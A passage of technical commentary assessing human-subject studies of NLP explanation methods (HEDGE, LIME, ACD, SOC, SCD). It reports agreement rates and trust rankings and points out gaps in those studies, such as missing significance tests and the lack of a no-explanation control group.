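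Chen and colleagues recruited nine people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants saw film reviews from IMDB with explanations and guessed whether the model had rated each review positive or negative, or said that they couldn't tell. There were 100 reviews. For the LSTM, the guesses matched the model's prediction at these rates:

| Explanation | Rate of correct guesses |
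|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.82 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.78 |
| ACD | 0.68 |

HEDGE's lead over ACD is large, but its lead over LIME is about four reviews in a hundred. Chen and colleagues report no significance tests. They showed people only the highest-scoring word or phrase of up to five words from each method, not the trees. The study therefore shows that HEDGE picks phrases from which people can guess a verdict, but not that a hierarchy helps them.

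Participants could also read the review. The LSTM was right about 87 per cent of the time, so someone who ignored the explanation and judged the review correctly would have matched the model's prediction about that often. A group that saw no explanations would have shown how much the phrases added. The low score for ACD suggests that people paid attention to the phrases and a poorly chosen one could mislead them.

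With HEDGE, the rate fell from 0.89 for the LSTM to 0.84 for a convolutional network and 0.75 for BERT, although BERT was the most accurate of the three. Chen and colleagues see a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Alternatively, BERT may use more of the review than a five-word phrase can convey, so that even a faithfully chosen phrase wouldn't let people reliably tell what it predicted.

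Jin and colleagues repeated the trust ranking with their own methods but didn't report how many people took part. For BERT on film reviews, participants ranked SOC significantly above ACD's scores and above a method based on Shapley values. All the displays arranged their scores on the same parse tree, so participants were choosing between scores, not ways of building trees. The other comparison used an LSTM that identifies relations in text, such as whether two people are siblings, and a clustering algorithm built the trees. Participants ranked SCD above contextual decomposition and above feeding the network each phrase alone, with a p-value below one in a million. A preference this consistent is a good reason to choose SCD for a display aimed at similar users. It doesn't show that their decisions would improve, because participants didn't have to make any decisions using the explanations.
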